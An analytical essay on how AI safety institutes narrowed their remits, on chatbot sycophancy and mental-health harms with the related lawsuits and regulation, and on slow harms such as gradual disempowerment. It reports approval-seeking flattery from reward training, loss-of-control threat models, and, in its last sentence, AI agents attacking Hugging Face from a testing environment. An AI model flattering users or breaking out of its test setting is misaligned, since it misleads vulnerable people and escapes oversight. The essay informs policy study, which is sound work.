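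That arrangement lasted 17 months, until a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and gave misinformation, disinformation and online safety to the culture department. It did not specify who would take over the work on AI bias. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave examples of action on social harms. They were mostly bans, such as one on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Narayan described the institute's job as helping to develop technical standards.

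Loss of control, meanwhile, became a higher priority. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

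### The American centre

The US institute, also founded in 2023, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In late 2024 it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

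In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American AI with that of adversaries, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both that national security standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would still meet them.

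The White House's AI Action Plan, published the following month, recommended deleting references to misinformation from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also recommended that the centre check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration evidently still regarded AI influence as a threat when it came from a foreign government.

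The table compares what each government named when it set or changed its institute's remit.

| Risk | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Included | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Included | Not named |
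| Persuasion and disinformation | Included | Not named | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Bias | Included | Excluded | Not named |

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. News reports that month said the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it continue publishing, arguing that open findings help researchers outside government and that the centre's tests had exposed security flaws in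 Chinese models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law.

Secrecy increased anyway. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary testing framework, but in September *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the White House had not released it. By late October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November the centre still had no permanent head and, according to ABC News, had stopped publishing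 its research.

Some results still reached the public through partners. In July the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the government chose the subject. The answers could help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

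### Other countries

Not all other governments followed. Singapore set up a body in 2023, and Australia still has an AI Safety Institute, which signed a cooperation agreement with its British counterpart in May 2026. Britain and Germany referred to "safety and security" in a joint statement the next month.

The network that connects the institutes changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) presents the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods. A name about measurement also suits members that disagree about which risks matter. In a joint exercise in July 2025, the members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, which are easier to agree on than bias or political speech.

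### Evidence, politics or comparative advantage?

Officials had evidence that dangerous capabilities were increasing. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* cites the institute's findings that models had reached PhD level on chemistry and biology questions and that every model's safeguards were vulnerable to attack. These findings justify more work on weapons, but they don't show that bias had become less harmful, because a model that gets better at chemistry can discriminate just as much as before. An institute with limited staff might still have to choose between the two, but Kyle did not give a staff shortage as a reason for the shift.

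The hacking results of 2026 have also helped make the case for concentrating on cyberattack much stronger, but they came too late to explain why ministers chose to do so. Burnham told Parliament that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

Politics explains the timing better. In the week of the renaming, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that Britain appeared to be falling into line with the Trump administration. Britain also had an industrial motive. On the day of the renaming, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and they presented the institute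 as a way to build public confidence and speed up adoption.

But the British change differed from Washington's policy. Kyle said in the Munich speech that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", although Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant fund under its new name, which offered up to £200,000 per project for work that included human oversight and control. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, which came four months after Munich, included nothing about human oversight or loss of control.

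Lutnick's statement helps identify the American motive, because he openly linked the new remit to a dispute about censorship and to the interests of American companies. He still kept hacking and weapons on the list, which suggests that the evidence on those risks persuaded people who distrusted the rest of the safety agenda.

Governments also have a comparative advantage in testing for some dangers, because they hold secret knowledge. A government institute can ask weapons scientists whether a model's answer would work. The British institute, for example, works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. A university can test a public chatbot for bias without this help.

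But the British government made that argument in 2023, in the same document that gave the institute its broad remit. Comparative advantage is a good reason to put weapons first, but it can't explain why the institute's remit included bias in 2023 but excluded it in 2025. Secret testing also limits what the public can learn. Kyle said Britain would share the results of its tests on models from around the world with allies but could not discuss them publicly. If access to secrets were all that mattered, the NSA could do all the testing, and outside researchers would learn very little from it.

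The British decision therefore probably had mixed causes. Rising capabilities and access to secrets were good reasons to strengthen the work on weapons and hacking. Politics is the most likely reason for announcing that week that the institute would not work on bias. In the United States, politics appears to have mattered more throughout.

### Did the work change as much as the names?

Britain's institute, AISI, continued to study social influence. It published at least four posts in its blog's Human Influence category between the renaming and June 2026, compared with one before. The first after the renaming was about whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, a subject the new remit might have seemed to rule out. The next two covered the large persuasion experiments and sycophancy, and the fourth introduced a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when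 asked.

The institute's Trends Report also looked at people's emotional dependence on AI companions. Beaumont, then its director, listed "socio-affective alignment", or how AI systems affect people's emotions and relationships, among the subjects of a new partnership with Google DeepMind. The ministers' speeches did not mention any of this work. Bias is different, because none of the blog's titles since the renaming mention it.

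The American centre seems to have published nothing comparable on persuasion or emotional dependence. The closest it came was in September 2025, when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That evaluation looked for one government's propaganda and didn't test whether the models' answers changed anyone's mind. Money may be part of the reason, since the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and large experiments with human participants are expensive.

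### The critics and the replies

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* gives the main objections to the British change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, warned it could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

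Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change", and that its staff were scientists who should not be deciding what counts as bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start". The early tests support Hogarth's claim better than the founding documents do. The institute's first technical blog post, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with safeguards. But the 2023 remit included bias, and the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks. Kyle promised both that the work would stay the same and that it would not focus on bias, which is consistent only if the institute was already doing little on bias.

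Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with these harms. In his letter, Kyle responded by naming the department's other programmes. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, but a competition that funds ways to reduce bias does not replace regular tests of the most advanced models, and the department has since been abolished.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, worried instead about superficial testing. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the possibility that the British institute would examine the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks could make unsafe military systems look safe. Khlaaf wanted evaluations to be independent of partnerships with industry. This objection matters more now that the British institute has agreements with several of the companies whose models it tests, and OpenAI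 has helped to pay for its alignment grants. Because testing is voluntary, the institute could not get the same access without these partnerships, but they also give it a reason to avoid offending the companies.

In the United States, the concern is political control as well as industry influence. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House supervision could lead officials to soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. Regular publication would help settle the question, because outsiders could check whether the centre reports unfavourable findings about American models as readily as it does about Chinese ones.

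## Did the chatbot harms of 2025 show that social influence was ranked too low?

Less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it released a ChatGPT update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Later that year, families sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT. The alleged cause of harm in these cases was the chatbot's own way of talking, with no propaganda campaign involved. Few companies or institutes had been testing for this kind of harm.

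### How training for approval produces flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval. Developers encourage it, usually by accident, when they use approval as a reward in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading an answer, and people often enjoy being told they are right. A user who asks whether to quit a job can rate the reply immediately but may not know for months whether the advice was good.

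Developers balance approval against other goals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In a simplified, invented version, the reward has two parts, where w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

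Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training pushes the model towards the candid answer at 20% and 30%, but towards flattery at 40%. If a developer starts at 20% and makes two changes that each add ten percentage points, either change looks harmless when tested alone, but together they make training push the model towards flattery.

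### The April 2025 update

OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

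OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model generally did well on the standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

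That last test was almost bound to give a favourable result, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

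Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented any of this. The old category measured whether a model could change people's minds, but this model's fault was agreeing with them. OpenAI also ran its severe-risk tests only on models that might be at the frontier, and this was a personality update to an existing model. The timing is therefore weak evidence against the April decision.

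OpenAI itself made a stronger criticism when it admitted that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. So a risk's place in the ranking affected how carefully the company checked for it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI also noticed that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The danger rises as more people confide in a model, even if the model stays the same, so capability tests can't detect the increase. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

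### What the figure of 1.2 million counts

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT conversations showed signs of serious distress. The table applies the shares from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) to a weekly audience of 800 million, as The Decoder did in its report.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
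| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The calculation for the second row is 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. Adding the rows together could count the same person up to three times. The message column is slightly broader for suicide because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

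These are estimates of how many people showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. Those signs are also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users are really planning suicide, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, and almost three-quarters would be false alarms. If a detector instead missed most real cases, the estimate could be far too low.

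Base rates also make the harm hard to measure. People planned suicide before chatbots existed, so any service with 800 million users will have many who are planning it. To tell whether ChatGPT raised the number, researchers would need to know how many of its users would have been planning suicide without it.

It is also unknown whether these conversations help more people than they hurt. If they made things worse for 3% of the 1.2 million and better for 2%, 36,000 people would be worse off and 24,000 better off. If the percentages were reversed, ChatGPT would be helping more people than it hurt. The estimate of 1.2 million fits both cases. But at that scale the quality of the answers matters a great deal, since a bad reply to 1% of these users would reach 12,000 people in a week.

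### Did the fixes work?

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve its chatbot's replies, and estimated that an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often than the August version. The company also ran tests on conversations chosen to be difficult.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards, earlier GPT-5 | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards, updated GPT-5 |
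|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The last two columns come from automated grading against standards that OpenAI wrote. The clinicians' judgements are more independent but still uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also don't measure what happened to the people who read the model's responses.

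Even so, the improvement is large enough to suggest that the problem was tractable and that OpenAI could have acted sooner. Nearly four months after the sycophancy episode, the company released a version of GPT-5 that met its standards in barely a quarter of difficult conversations about psychosis and similar symptoms. It didn't add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its baseline safety tests until October.

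In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over many messages. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. OpenAI may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, where a harmful purpose can also emerge gradually. Money spent on chatbot safety could therefore reduce some of the risks that companies rank above social influence.

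### What researchers found about dependence and advice

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from randomised trials, but there are few of them. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

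Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

The finding about heavy use attracts the most concern, but it is correlational. The researchers assigned participants a type of chatbot but let them decide how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can show whether one design is better than another, but not whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it.

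Experiments on advice give clearer evidence of harm, though of a milder kind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

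Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This suggests that competition for users may encourage sycophancy. However, the experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation, and people may behave differently once they see the friend they argued with.

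Emotional use is already common. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

The institute also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, which resemble symptoms of withdrawal. The posts are good evidence that dependence exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because a thousand posts an hour is few for a community of about 2.5 million, and people untroubled by the outage had no reason to post. The institute has also run randomised trials on the subject, but its Trends Report gives no results from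 them on dependence.

### The lawsuits

Courts have not decided whether chatbots caused the deaths in the best-known cases, though they might eventually do so in others. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that its chatbot had drawn her teenage son into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026. Court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A settlement leaves no public finding about what the chatbot did.

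There are more cases against OpenAI, and they are still open. In February 2026 a California court grouped 12 of them into one proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight that lawyers described when they asked for the grouping. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

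Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused his death. The lack of another obvious cause helps the family's argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on cases like this, saying the first court filings often leave out important circumstances.

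The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Makers of a defective product can be liable even if they were not careless, so OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the court in Garcia's case treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

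In April 2026 a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI continue. The case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the judge rejected an argument that the case should end because the family had also sued in a state court. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

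### What regulators did

In the United States, state governments acted first. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue under the law. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots used by children.

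State attorneys general then began suing OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. A deception case may be easier to win than one accusing a company of causing a death, since the state usually doesn't have to show what would have happened to a particular person otherwise.

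Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how fragile voluntary safeguards can be. The company had restricted what minors could do on its service, but in October, 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). The company also planned to auction its users' private chats on 1 December. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts involved, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Oregon secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

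### Was the risk ranked too low?

Those who think social influence was ranked too low can point to people who have died, while the case for giving engineered pathogens a high rank depends mostly on forecasts. They can also point to the number of people exposed and to the companies' incentive to keep them talking. The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. In April 2025, users complained about obvious flattery within days. They are less likely to complain about subtler flattery, which participants in the experiments on advice preferred.

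These harms, however terrible for the families, may fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, as is usually argued, but nobody has shown that they do. If ChatGPT caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, the toll would be 12. At one in 1,000, it would be 1,200, which is close to the threshold. Existing evidence isn't enough to tell which rate is more accurate, or to rule out that ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes.

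Another argument is that consumer law is better suited to these harms than a framework built around catastrophes. It can compensate victims, punish false advertising and set rules for children, none of which a capability threshold can do. But it is slow: the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, and their case was still in the coordinated group of cases the following summer. Consumer law also isn't limited to social harms. Iowa's lawsuit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, a category of risk that companies rank near the top.

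Capability thresholds also work poorly for sycophancy because they depend on new abilities, and a less capable model can be just as flattering as a frontier one. Much of the litigation concerns GPT-4o, which had been available since 2024. A minor update can suddenly make a model more sycophantic, so companies need to test every release for sycophancy and emotional reliance, including those too small to trigger a review under a safety framework.

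Before 2025, developers ranked sycophancy, one part of social influence, too low. The best evidence is OpenAI's admission about its review process, and the speed of the later improvements suggests that modest effort would have reduced the risk much earlier. This doesn't show that sycophancy deserves more money than cyber defence, or that companies underrated political persuasion, which is a separate ability with its own evidence. A sycophancy test that could block a release would have dealt with most of the problem, without adding sycophancy to the list of catastrophic risks.

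OpenAI could also find out how severe the harm is. It already releases updates in stages, so it could give a new safeguard to a random group of users first and compare them with everyone else a few weeks later. With a million people in each group, a safeguard that cut signs of suicidal planning by a tenth would lower the count from about 1,500 to 1,350, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The company would have to be confident that the delay did not endanger the second group, and it would need to follow up with some users to learn whether they were safer or had only stopped telling ChatGPT how they felt.

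## Do the rankings leave out slow and widespread harms?

The harm from a flattering chatbot can build up over weeks of conversation. Other harms could build up over decades and across a whole society, and a ranking designed around disasters may leave them out.

### How the criteria exclude gradual harm

Suppose AI summaries draw readers away from local newspapers, the newspapers lay off reporters, and town councils become more corrupt because nobody is watching them. If this costs each of 10,000 towns $100,000 a year, the total is $1 billion a year. That equals the financial threshold in OpenAI's 2026 legal framework, but the framework counts only single incidents, so it would leave this harm out. Testing a model before release would not have predicted the damage, because no particular model caused it.

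The most disputed criterion in OpenAI's 2025 framework is that a harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz sees the point of it, since people can deal with some harms after they start. But he says persuasion might be different, because the people who could stop it might already have been persuaded not to.

A slow harm can still meet this criterion if it is permanent. The measurement and severity criteria are bigger obstacles. For example, a country could lose its democracy without the harm reaching OpenAI's severity threshold.

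Slow and widespread harms are missing mainly from company frameworks. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study put power centralisation and false information among the five most severe risks.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. The effects spread quickly through almost every part of society, and the system becomes harder to stop as it gains power.

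On the accumulative route, many less powerful AI systems cause separate problems, each limited at first to a few sectors. These problems worsen one another and weaken society's ability to correct them, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Gradual causes can have a sudden result. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or above the chain may never stop. In a society, this average could rise slowly from 0.5 to 0.9 without people noticing much until a shock arrived.

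Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has spread, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The trigger is a cyberattack, which companies already track, so better cyber defence would help on this route too, but the companies' frameworks do not cover the earlier years in which society weakened.

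One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as a reason to monitor it, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and until somebody estimates them, the monitors will struggle to tell a bad year from an approaching collapse.

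### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to human disempowerment that requires neither a cyberattack nor a power-seeking AI system. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

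Once AI makes better and cheaper decisions than people, companies that keep people in charge lose business to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People who no longer earn wages lose their bargaining power and much of their influence as customers. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue.

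The obvious remedies can then make people more dependent. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens rely on a state that no longer needs their support. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have little say in the economy and the state. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because every system could do its job properly while society drifted away from what people want.

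A ranking of dangerous capabilities covers slow, widespread harms poorly because the capability that causes them is ordinary competence at work. No company will set a danger threshold for a skill such as accounting.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that humanity would lose power if people lost their wages to AI. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. They can still decide what to buy, and governments can tax anything the AI systems earn. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused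 by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It matters less for the ranking, because a world where a few dozen people hold all the power would be terrible for almost everyone else. The essay also accepts that economic, cultural and political losses could concentrate power this way without anyone planning to seize it.

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. *Also very rough response* replies that the argument still works under a common meaning of the word, that AI systems do what their developers want and approve. It would fail only if alignment meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said that, of the critics' assumptions, the one about AI rights was most likely to fail first. If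 AI systems could own property, people would no longer receive all the income from capital.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, which applies to Kasirzadeh as well. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise, and the conflict could slow the adoption of AI, lead countries to take different paths or cause a crisis of its own. The history of technology supports Jedlička's point. But resistance works only while governments and companies still need the people who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

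A few people question whether the outcome would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit, suggested that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence during the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and could still vote and earn a living alongside them.

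### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who correctly predicted that AI would not flood the 2024 elections with effective disinformation, would also move slow harms up the ranking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and they expect its effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the models improve. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

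Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal in this sense, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance, a declining free press and the concentration of power become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. They think these harms resemble Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but they blame people and organisations pursuing their own interests, and they doubt that the result would be existential. Kasirzadeh ranks social harms higher because they could end in collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues do so because people could permanently lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms are serious enough to rank higher even if neither happens.

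They also distrust the forecasts behind many rankings. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. They would put more effort into resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Their proposals include protecting the press and labour markets, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems, and requiring companies to report incidents. Most of these would help in a pandemic, a wave of fraud or a crisis nobody had foreseen.

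Recent experience supports the view that social effects are hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that delusions linked to chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on slow adoption is less convincing for misuse. A hospital may need years to approve a new AI system, but a criminal can use a hacking model the day it becomes available. They also expect AI systems to prove themselves on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so from a testing environment, before they had proved themselves in this way.

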